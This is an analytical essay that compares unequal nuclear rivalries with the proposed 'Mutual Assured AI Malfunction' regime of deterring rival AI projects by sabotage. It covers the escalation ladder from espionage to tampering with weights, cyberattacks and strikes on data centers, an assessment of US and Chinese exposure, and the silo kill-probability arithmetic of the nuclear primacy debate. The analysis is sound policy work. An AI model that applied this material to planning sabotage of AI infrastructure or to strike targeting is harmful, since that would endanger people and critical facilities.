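# What unequal nuclear vulnerability shows about deterrence between rival AI projects

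## Unequal nuclear rivals and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each built forces large and well protected enough to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Other nuclear rivalries have been more unequal. China faced the United States for decades with a small arsenal, Pakistan has threatened to use nuclear weapons first against a stronger India, and Israel has never publicly acknowledged having any.

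Some strategists expect states to try to stop one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. One country's project may be much easier to cripple than another's. If so, the superpower standoff is a poor precedent, and unequal nuclear rivalries deserve closer study.

### Why mutual vulnerability counts as stable

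In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara (1967) defined the American goal as a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He called this assured destruction. A first strike in this sense, or disarming strike, is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Forces that can survive such an attack and retaliate give their owner a second-strike capability. McNamara listed 1,000 underground missile launchers, 656 launchers on submarines that mostly stayed hidden at sea, and about 600 bombers. He estimated that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads, so the United States could lose four-fifths of them and still have enough to do that damage.

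That surplus addressed a worry from the decade before, that a small nuclear force might be unable to retaliate after an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the belief, held by many commentators at the time, that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. It considered a columnist's example of ten American bombers facing ten thousand Soviet missiles. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that only a near-direct hit could break, Wohlstetter estimated that each had around a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Survival was also only one of six requirements. The force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate its air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

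The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the account of stability that most later writers use. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, but whoever draws first probably lives, so each has a reason to draw and knows that the other does too. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by hurrying. Schelling's condition for a stable balance is therefore that neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. This mutual vulnerability means that each side can do unacceptable harm to the other whoever strikes first, and it does not require equal arsenals.

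He compared the arrangement to the old diplomatic custom of exchanging hostages, with whole populations as the hostages. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from the same period, Schelling (2005) concluded that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, and that they can act on it without trusting each other.

This reasoning conflicts with some ordinary moral intuitions. On Schelling's view, weapons that can destroy missiles on the ground are more dangerous than weapons that can only kill civilians. They are most useful before the opponent's missiles launch, so they give their owner a reason to shoot first, which weapons that can only kill civilians do not. Yet counterforce, which means targeting an opponent's weapons rather than its cities, sounds more humane, and McNamara (1962) had recommended it on those grounds in his *"No Cities" Speech*.

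Small forces are the difficult case, and Schelling worked an example. Suppose a defender needs 100 surviving missiles to make retaliation frightening, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. Against 200 missiles the attacker must fire about 200. Against 400 it must fire 800, and against 800 it must fire 2,400. In general the attacker needs roughly

$$M = N \log_2 \frac{N}{R}$$

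missiles, where $N$ is the size of the defender's force and $R$ the number of survivors that would deter. The ratio $M/N$ climbs from 1 to 2 to 3 as the defender's force doubles and doubles again, so the larger force is harder to disarm in proportion as well as in total. Schelling thought that between small arsenals an advantage of 2 or 3 to 1 might allow one side to dominate, while between large ones it might take 10 to 1.

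The example assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least cannot see which targets it has already hit. The result also depends heavily on $R$. If ten surviving weapons would deter as well as a hundred, disarming the force of 200 takes nearly 900 missiles instead of 200. Much of the argument about small arsenals is about the value of $R$, which depends on the attacker's willingness to risk retaliation as much as on either side's weapons.

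A weak force can also endanger its owner. In his 1962 address, McNamara warned that a small, vulnerable national arsenal would invite a pre-emptive strike if a major adversary thought its owner might well use it independently. The strategist Herman Kahn argued, in a passage reproduced in a Hudson Institute publication, that an exposed force tempts the enemy to attack and may also compel it to, because the enemy can guess that the owner feels pressure to use the force before losing it. So when one side is much more exposed to a crippling attack than the other, the situation is uncomfortable for both.

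### Rivalries that do not fit the superpower model

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives estimates of usable warhead stockpiles as of January 2026. The ratios below follow from those estimates.

| Rivals | Warheads in stockpile | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States | 4,400 and 3,700 | 1.2 to 1 |
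| United States and China | 3,700 and 620 | 6 to 1 |
| India and Pakistan | 190 and 170 | 1.1 to 1 |
| United States and North Korea | 3,700 and 60 | 62 to 1 |

Only the first row resembles the Cold War model. The gap between the United States and China is much wider if one counts only deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The United States has 1,770 of these and China has perhaps 34. Kristensen and Korda think China keeps nearly all its other warheads in storage. China is adding warheads faster than any other country, but according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a Chinese arsenal of 1,000 in 2030 would still be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian one.

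Counting warheads is least helpful for comparing India and Pakistan, whose stockpiles are nearly equal. India has stronger conventional forces and a maturing set of aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines to carry its warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have begun to put about a dozen warheads on a single submarine for occasional patrols. Pakistan is still developing and testing its sea-based weapons. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to hit Pakistani air and missile bases that, in Kristensen and Korda's assessment, have nuclear missions. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, though this was not a disarming strike and both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

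North Korea is the extreme case, with about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more against a US arsenal some sixty times larger. By Schelling's arithmetic, a force that small should be easy to dominate, but an American president might not rely on the arithmetic when a mistake could mean losing a city. Israel, with about 90 undeclared warheads, is not in the table because it has no nuclear-armed rival next door. It is relevant here because it keeps its arsenal secret.

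These totals don't show which rival could disarm the other. A stockpile includes weapons in storage, weapons reserved for other enemies and weapons unsuited to a disarming strike, and missiles on trucks are harder to target than missiles in silos. But the ratios are enough to show that most nuclear rivals are not equally vulnerable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied the language of deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They feared a "strategic monopoly", in which one state gets so far ahead in AI that no rival can resist it. They thought the most likely route was an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people,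 each generation designing the next, until a lead of a few months becomes one that nobody can close.

A rival watching this has two outcomes to fear. If the project succeeds, its owner might develop weapons that cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. If the developers lose control of it, everyone is in danger, including the developers' allies. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred that any great power would threaten to sabotage the project, and do so if necessary, rather than wait to see which happened. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and offered it partly as a description of the present. They judged that the leading AI powers already live under MAIM, whether or not they realize it, because a dangerous AI project is so easy to disrupt.

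The means of sabotage form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. A state that needs faster results can turn to overt cyberattacks on a data center's cooling systems or on the power plants that supply it. Above these are kinetic attacks, or physical strikes on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought probably unnecessary. On the top rung, the attacker threatens things its rival values other than AI.

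The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff between the superpowers. In both regimes each side knows that both are vulnerable, and this knowledge is supposed to deter them from a move they would otherwise be tempted to make. That move is a nuclear first strike under MAD and a bid for AI dominance under MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expected MAIM to exist alongside MAD, with AI projects becoming one more thing that rivals could hold at risk.

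### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

Critics argued that the proposal did not meet the requirements of MAD. In September 2025 Hendrycks replied, together with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same center but not one of the original three. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) described the parallel with MAD as a teaching device and said that the two structures differ significantly. MAD works by retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state pre-emptively disables a rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, whether or not the rival has attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argued that MAIM therefore needs no secure second strike. They also argued that the victim does not have to know who was responsible, since a government that expects sabotage has a reason for caution whoever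 carries it out.

Strategists usually reserve their word "pre-emption" for a strike against an attack that seems about to begin, and call an attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability "preventive". Sabotage of an unfinished AI system is mostly preventive in this sense, and the abstract of the original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage".

Under the clarification, a MAIM attack targets the AI project itself, whereas a nuclear first strike targets the force that would retaliate and fails if enough of that force survives. The project is not yet a weapon and cannot be used to retaliate unless it is already very capable, so any retaliation has to come from elsewhere in the victim's arsenal.

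A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation because carrying it out directly benefits the saboteur. Retaliating after a nuclear attack gives the victim little except revenge, and strategists spent years worrying about whether a government would do it. Carrying out a MAIM threat damages a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because interference, and having to guard against it, would slow that state down. But Schelling thought a balance was unstable when attacking directly benefits the attacker. The more useful sabotage is, and the sooner it has to happen to be useful, the more tempted a state will be to act without waiting.

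Protection also has a different effect under MAIM than it does between nuclear powers. Schelling held that a country could be better off if its enemy's missile submarines were safe, since an enemy that doesn't fear for its deterrent has less reason to strike early. Under MAIM, a well-protected project alarms rivals because they can no longer stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and they advise states not to harden their AI development in ways that others could read as a drastic escalation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain that this leaves a narrow range for security at the leading projects, which has to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in and do damage. They favor an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI and rate the risk of war under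 a sabotage regime as high.

The two sides may not meet that condition to the same degree. Hendrycks and Khoja thought frontier projects were vulnerable in general because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most labs is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. These reasons do not imply that rival projects are equally vulnerable. A state that could wreck its rival's project while keeping its own out of reach would not need to fear the same treatment, so deterrence would no longer be mutual.

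### What an assessor has to find out

An assessment of such a rivalry has to begin with how many sites and suppliers each project depends on and whether the other side knows where they are. This exposure matters only if an attack would work. A nuclear strike has to leave the other side too few weapons for a serious reply, while sabotage has to delay a project long enough to make a difference. That second threshold is harder to define and probably harder to estimate.

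Nobody can be sure of either result beforehand, so the assessor also has to ask how much doubt is enough to deter an attack. A nine-in-ten chance of destroying every enemy warhead may still be far too risky, while the same chance of ruining a training run could look worthwhile if the victim has no painful way to respond. A state may also suspect that its rival has weapons or computers it cannot find, which might make it hold back or lead it to strike early on a guess.

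The contest also involves more than the forces or projects that seem to be at issue. A state with a weakly defended program may hold something else hostage, such as a city within easy range of its guns or an industry its rival cannot do without. One side may care more about the outcome and accept more risk for it, a difference strategists call the balance of resolve. The weaker side may threaten to escalate early, as Pakistan does when it warns that it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, but others must believe the threat for it to work.

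Most governments accept one-sided vulnerability only as long as they must. To escape it, they build more weapons, hide or disperse the ones they have, or hurry to finish the ones in development. A stronger rival that sees this may decide it has to strike soon or lose the chance.

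## Finding out which AI project is more exposed

An AI project is concentrated if losing a few sites or suppliers would cripple it, and dispersed if not. Deciding which label fits the United States or China is hard because a national AI project has several parts: large data centers, electricity to run them, chip factories, the weights of its trained models, and researchers. Some of these are easy to find and take years to rebuild, while others are very hard to find or very easy to copy. Each country also currently has several competing companies rather than a single project, though its government might combine them in a crisis.

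### The gap in compute

The United States is far ahead of China in compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centers) that trains and runs AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts about 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news story about Epoch's analysis. China's share is closer to 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are less powerful.

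Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the United States has about six times as much compute installed as Chinese firms have available in total. The Chinese figure in any such ratio is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

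### Large data centers

The table gives Epoch AI's late-November 2026 estimates for the five sites with the most power capacity, all of which are American. It also includes one Chinese site, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for comparison. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
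| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI and Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 |

None of these sites is a secret. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* describes how its researchers find them. They start from company announcements and news reports, then study satellite images and permits, and sometimes infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. Their estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five. At Horinger, Epoch dated the opening of three buildings largely from satellite pictures, using clues such as blurred fans on the cooling towers and, at one building, cars parked out front. A government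 with its own satellites and spies should do better than a small private group like Epoch.

Sites below 100 megawatts are hard to find in any country. As of September 2026, the map in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites that were mostly in the United States. These gaps probably protect China more than the United States. Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) counted 633 hyperscale and large data centers in China in 2023, any of which could hold AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to estimate the national total from outside, but could only express the hope that the US government had a credible secret estimate.

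A new data center takes about two years to build in either the United States or China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, although OpenAI powered up the first phase of Abilene in 13 months. Buildings at Horinger, in China, have also taken about two years each. These are peacetime figures for builders who can get chips, and the delay to a whole project would depend on what else survived an attack.

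Nobody can copy a data center, but its work can move to another one with spare capacity, and the United States has a lot of spare capacity. According to Epoch AI, the leading labs probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, so a government could redirect some of the rest to a lab that had lost a site.

### Power supply

Power plants and transmission lines are at least as visible as the data centers they supply, and a data center stops when it loses power. The chips survive, so it can restart once the power is restored, but repairs could take a long time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list queues for grid connections and shortages of electrical equipment among the main causes of delay at new sites. Some American developers avoid the queues by building their own generators next to the data center. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*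 (2026) points out that those projects still compete for scarce turbines.

China is better placed in energy. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate it ahead of a group of countries they call the G7+ in this layer of the AI industry. American data centers of all kinds used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and Chinese ones used 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. That gap is much smaller than the one in AI compute. China seems to have enough power for a much larger AI effort but not enough chips.

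### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers

The closest thing to a real test of how data centers fare under attack came in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran retaliated across the region, and on March 1 it damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. According to Brookings, AWS confirmed structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that Iran struck the Bahrain site deliberately and that the site supported American military operations, but Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage there to debris from a downed drone.

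CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive, affecting everything from banking to consumer services. On March 11, a strike on a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran disrupted pay for parts of Iran's own military. About a month after the first attacks, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute. Iran also threatened a $30 billion AI data center in the Emirates, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, but did not carry out the threat.

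None of these four accounts gives the length of the outages. An assessor would ask for that number first, but it would be an imperfect guide, because restoring a bank's website differs from restarting the training of a frontier model.

The strikes are also weak evidence about an attack on American or Chinese soil. The Gulf sites were within range of cheap drones, in countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was already under attack when it hit them. Most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own country's borders, which the Modern War Institute expects to protect them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. CSIS urged Washington to announce that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, but an attacker could guess how Washington might respond to missiles landing in Texas without any announcement. The Gulf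 strikes do show that a government at war will treat data centers as targets, which is a good reason to worry about the frontier AI sites that American companies plan to build in the region.

### Chip supply

Advanced chip factories are few, easy to find and slow to rebuild. The think tank ITIF (2025), using a 2023 working paper, put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make the most complex logic chips at 92%. 何 noted that Taiwanese plants also do nearly all the packaging of advanced AI chips, which joins a processor to its memory and turns it into a usable part. So an American project with data centers in many states gets almost all its new chips through one island, which is close to China and which China claims as its own.

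Losing Taiwan's factories would stop most of the growth in computing power, though chips already in use would keep working. That growth has been fast, with the power capacity of the largest data center doubling about every ten months since mid-2024. China would lose chips too, which might help deter it from attacking the factories.

China is short of chips even in peacetime. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

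Chinese labs make up part of the difference by smuggling chips and renting compute. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts, which exceeds the capacity of Colossus 2. These chips are hard for an opponent to sabotage because their owners have good reason to hide where they are.

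Rented chips are easier to take away. In spring 2026 the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Beijing had told Chinese companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, which left the hardware within reach of American rules. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that in November the US government closed the loophole that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with the withdrawal of licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would widen the US lead in compute from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. The United States could therefore halve China's compute relative to its own without a physical attack.

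For semiconductors generally, Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks as the United States. But the United States depends on China for raw materials. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reported that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking.

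### Model weights

Weights are the hardest part of a project to destroy, because they are only numbers in a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If a lab keeps copies in several places, it can lose a data center without losing any finished models. A training run in progress is a little more vulnerable, but developers save copies as they go and lose only the work done since the last surviving copy. Satellites can't count these copies, so an attacker could never be sure of having found them all, which makes weights more like missile submarines than missile silos.

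Wohlstetter warned that surviving an attack was only one of the requirements for bombers, and the same is true of AI models. A model needs chips to run on, and a lab would need a great many of them for its models to do AI research. Copies also don't help much against covert tampering unless the lab kept an earlier version that it knows is clean.

Each copy of the weights is also one more thing to guard. After a theft, the owner still has its weights, but a rival gets the product of an expensive training run. A lab that worries about spies will therefore want very few copies, even though keeping many in different places would better protect the weights from bombs.

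Publishing the weights removes this conflict but gives the model to everyone. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and no attack could now get rid of them. Analysts disagree about how far China's models trail the American frontier. A Brookings comparison of the two countries' strategies puts China's top models several months or more behind, whereas Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides as level on models.

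Even a lab that lost every copy of its own work could start again from a free model. The setback would depend on how much better its own models had been, which outsiders cannot easily judge if the lab had not released them.

### Researchers

Leading researchers are easy to identify, since many put their names on papers, and they take years to train. But they work for several rival firms in each country, and what one team learns spreads as people publish and change jobs, so losing one team would hurt a company much more than its country.

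The United States has long relied on attracting experts from abroad. Citing Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* that the number arriving is dropping sharply. According to MeriTalk, the same survey found China ahead in AI publications and citations. These trends suggest that the United States would now find lost expertise harder to replace, though they are unrelated to sabotage.

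A lab's researchers cannot be copied, but AI models may soon do their work. Rhodium Group thinks that models able to build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be near. A lab with such models could replace its research staff with weights it can copy, and would depend more than ever on having enough chips to run them.

### Why "concentrated" has no single answer

The American effort is more concentrated than its number of sites suggests. Epoch's map had grown to 99 data centers by late November, including 15 in Texas, 7 in Ohio and 7 in Virginia. The five largest, all American, have 28% of the power capacity on the map. If the map still covers about 44% of the world's AI compute, and compute is roughly proportional to power capacity, those five have around an eighth of the world's total and a sixth of America's. Colossus 2 alone would have about a twentieth of the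 American total.

If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, it had about 2 million in total, and Horinger's 81,000 would be 4% of that. The share is probably lower today, because China has added chips since. So China would lose about the same share of its compute with Horinger as the United States would with Colossus 2, or a little less.

Without its five largest sites, the United States would still have around five times as much compute as China. Colossus 2 alone has nearly three-quarters as much as all of China had at the end of 2025. China has less compute to lose, but Chinese labs that are already short of chips can spare little of it.

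Exposure also depends on who owns the compute. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share alone at roughly a quarter. A failure inside one company could affect many sites at once, however far apart they are.

Comparing national totals may also be a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success in AI depends on how much compute a single project has. In its scenario, China holds 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that into one national effort. Two-thirds of China's current share would be about 7% of the world total, well below Google's share, although Google does not spend all of its compute on frontier research. China might catch up with an individual American lab by pooling its chips, but if it moved them to a few large sites, they would also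 be easier to find and attack.

The scores below are rough judgments of how much harm a rival could do by attacking each part, based on how visible it is, how long it takes to replace and whether copies can stand in for it.

| Part | United States | China | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Medium: easy to find, but many sites and much spare compute | Medium to high: harder to find, but little spare compute | China, if a rival can find the sites |
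| Power supply | Medium: slow grid connections and scarce equipment | Low to medium: stronger energy supply | United States |
| Chip supply | High: nearly all new AI chips pass through Taiwan | Very high: low domestic output, reliance on smuggled and rented chips | China |
| Model weights | Low for destruction, high for theft | Low: the best open models are already public | United States, through theft |
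| Researchers | Medium: fewer experts arriving from abroad | Medium: strong research output, but little evidence on how replaceable key teams are | Unclear |

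## Estimating whether a disarming strike would succeed: the debate over US nuclear primacy

A government that has found its rival's weapons still has to estimate how many an attack would destroy. In 2006, two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, started a long public argument about one such estimate by modelling a surprise US nuclear attack on Russia. They concluded in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy all of another major power's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. If they were right, the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War was nearly over.

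They used formulas that defense analysts had relied on for decades. The main one is short enough to work by hand, and knowing it makes most of the later dispute easier to follow.

### One warhead against one silo

A missile silo is an underground launch tube, reinforced so that only a very close explosion will wreck it. The lethal radius ($LR$) is the greatest distance at which a given warhead would still destroy a given silo. The circular error probable ($CEP$) measures accuracy: it is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. The chance that a working warhead destroys the silo is then

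$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/CEP)^2}$$

If a warhead has a lethal radius of 200 meters and a CEP of 100 meters, the ratio is 2 and its square is 4, so a working warhead lands too far away to destroy the silo only one time in sixteen, or (1/2)^4. But some missiles fail to launch or break down on the way. If 80% of them work, each warhead has a 75% chance of destroying its silo. A second warhead, sent on a different missile, succeeds in three-quarters of the cases where the first one failed, which raises the chance of destroying the silo to 93.75%.

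An attacker with a 93.75% chance of destroying each silo is much less likely to destroy all of them. Against 20 silos, the chance that none survives is 0.9375 to the 20th power, or a little over 27%. Against 320 silos, 20 survive on average, and the chance that none does is about one in a billion.

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this example. The row for harder silos uses the rough rule that pressure close to a nuclear explosion falls with the cube of distance.

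| Assumption | Chance that none of 20 silos survives | Average survivors out of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Two warheads per silo, as above | 27.5% | 20 |
| CEP 20% larger | 12% | 32 |
| CEP 50% larger | 1.6% | 60 |
| Only 70% of missiles work | 8% | 38 |
| Silos withstand 50% more pressure | 16% | 28 |
| Three warheads per silo | 73% | 5 |
| Four warheads per silo | 92% | 1.25 |

An attacker with plenty of spare warheads can therefore make up for mediocre ones, provided that the failures are independent of one another.

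### The simulated attack on Russia

Lieber and Press thought the balance had shifted because Russia's forces had decayed while American ones improved. In a shorter article, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), they calculated that Russia had 58% fewer intercontinental missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Russian submarine patrols had fallen from about 60 in 1990 to about two a year. Meanwhile, the US Navy had given its submarines more accurate missiles, many with more powerful warheads.

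Lieber and Press's scenario had 2,890 American weapons and 799 Russian targets, or about 3.6 weapons per target. These figures come from a letter by the political scientist James Wirtz in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange between Lieber and Press and three critics. Lieber and Press aimed the most accurate weapons at the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones at the forces that could react soonest. They assigned every Russian weapon system at least one warhead from a submarine or a stealthy cruise missile, because Russia would have the most trouble detecting those.

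The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. Lieber and Press then reran it with weapons 20% less accurate, with only 70% of weapons working, and with silos 50% harder. Each time, the attack still destroyed the whole strategic arsenal. The large number of weapons per target makes this result less surprising. In the 20-silo example, with four warheads per silo, the attacker still has at least a 75% chance of destroying all the silos after any one of those changes.

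Lieber and Press did not think an attack was likely or sure to work. They also thought their simple plan might understate what the United States could do, since a real attack might begin by striking Russia's command posts and radars.

Wirtz objected more to the scenario than to the arithmetic. The scenario assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. It also assumed that the United States got its own forces fully ready without anyone noticing, and that Russia could not launch before the first warheads arrived. In Wirtz's view, these assumptions guaranteed that a US first strike would succeed. None of the three reported tests changed any of these assumptions.

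### Errors that warheads share

Multiplying probabilities, as in the silo example, assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. But missiles of one type have the same motors and guidance, so a single flaw could make many of them fail together, and nobody has ever fired hundreds of them at once. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American counterforce, lists reliability, bias and fratricide among the constraints on a disarming strike. Bias is a systematic error that shifts many warheads in the same direction. Fratricide occurs when one warhead's explosion disables the next to arrive, so a second shot at the same silo may add less to the chance of destroying it than the formula implies.

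Shared errors can change the chance of destroying every silo without changing the average number that survive. Suppose that the attack on 20 silos must either work everywhere or fail everywhere, with the same 93.75% chance for each silo as before. The average number of survivors is still 1.25, but the chance of destroying all 20 rises from about 27% to 93.75%, and the chance that all 20 survive rises from practically nothing to 6.25%. A leader who knows only the average can't tell which of these situations applies. If there is one chance in ten that a hidden fault would make the whole missile force miss, adding more of those missiles can't raise the odds of success above 90%.

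An error in the accuracy estimate could affect all the missiles at once. In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) pointed out that the true figures are secret and that public estimates of missile accuracy differ by 30% or more. They placed Lieber and Press's estimates at the optimistic end. If those estimates were too optimistic, and accuracy fell by a further 20% in wartime, the missiles might land 40 to 50% farther from their targets than the model assumed. In the silo example, an error of that size cuts the chance of complete success from 27% to between 1.6% and 3.4%.

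### Mobile missiles and warning time

The formula also works only if the attacker knows where the target is. Russia had 291 SS-25 missiles, which travel on large trucks. According to Blair and Chen, in the model either all of them were in their 40 garrisons, or about nine were outside and visible to American satellites. Experts with access to intelligence had told Blair and Chen that at least one regiment, and often two, was normally in the field.

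The Russian nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig raised the same objection in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), writing that very little was known about these patrols. Some evidence suggested that up to a quarter of the missiles were supposed to be on patrol in peacetime, and Podvig thought it a stretch to assume that none were. Lieber and Press replied in the comments below the post that they were claiming only that the whole mobile force was sometimes in garrison. They based this on interviews with a few experts.

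Both sides relied on unnamed sources, so an outsider can't settle the point. But the uncertainty is worse for the attacker, who must choose a day when no missiles are in the field and know that none are. If the United States had an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each of a regiment's nine missiles, it would destroy all nine only 39% of the time, and all eighteen missiles of two regiments 15% of the time. Blair and Chen thought the estimate of surviving Russian weapons should rise from zero to between a handful and several tens.

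Warning time creates a different problem, because Russia could launch its missiles before the attacking warheads reach their silos. Land-based missiles take 25 to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, long enough for the other side to detect them and launch its own. Submarine missiles fired from nearby take about 15 minutes or less. Blair and Chen agreed with Lieber and Press that Russia would probably launch too late, but only by somewhere between seconds and a few minutes, and they doubted that any cautious planner would count on that margin. A Russian launch on warning is the most extreme shared error. If Russia has a 10% chance of launching in time, an otherwise perfect attack has a 10% chance of failing.

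Lieber and Press argued that Russia might get no warning, because its radar coverage had a gap facing the Pacific. Podvig replied that the gap was small and that missiles fired from the Pacific could not cover every target. Lieber and Press answered that stealth bombers and cruise missiles could attack western Russia instead.

The preparations might also reveal the attack hours or days earlier. American bombers did not normally have nuclear weapons on board. Blair and Chen wrote that arming the first of them would take at least 12 hours, that readying most of the force would take about three days, and that Russia could easily detect the process. Podvig added that Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension before any attack, during which they could disperse their forces.

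Wirtz argued that Russia's forces are most exposed when relations are calm and no American leader has a reason to attack. If a crisis supplied a reason, Russia would send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles into the forests, and the United States would lose its chance to disarm it. Lieber and Press largely conceded this. They called a surprise attack in peacetime very unlikely, and *The End of MAD?* itself said that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. They still worried that Russia's submarines and mobile missiles might not stay hidden even after dispersing.

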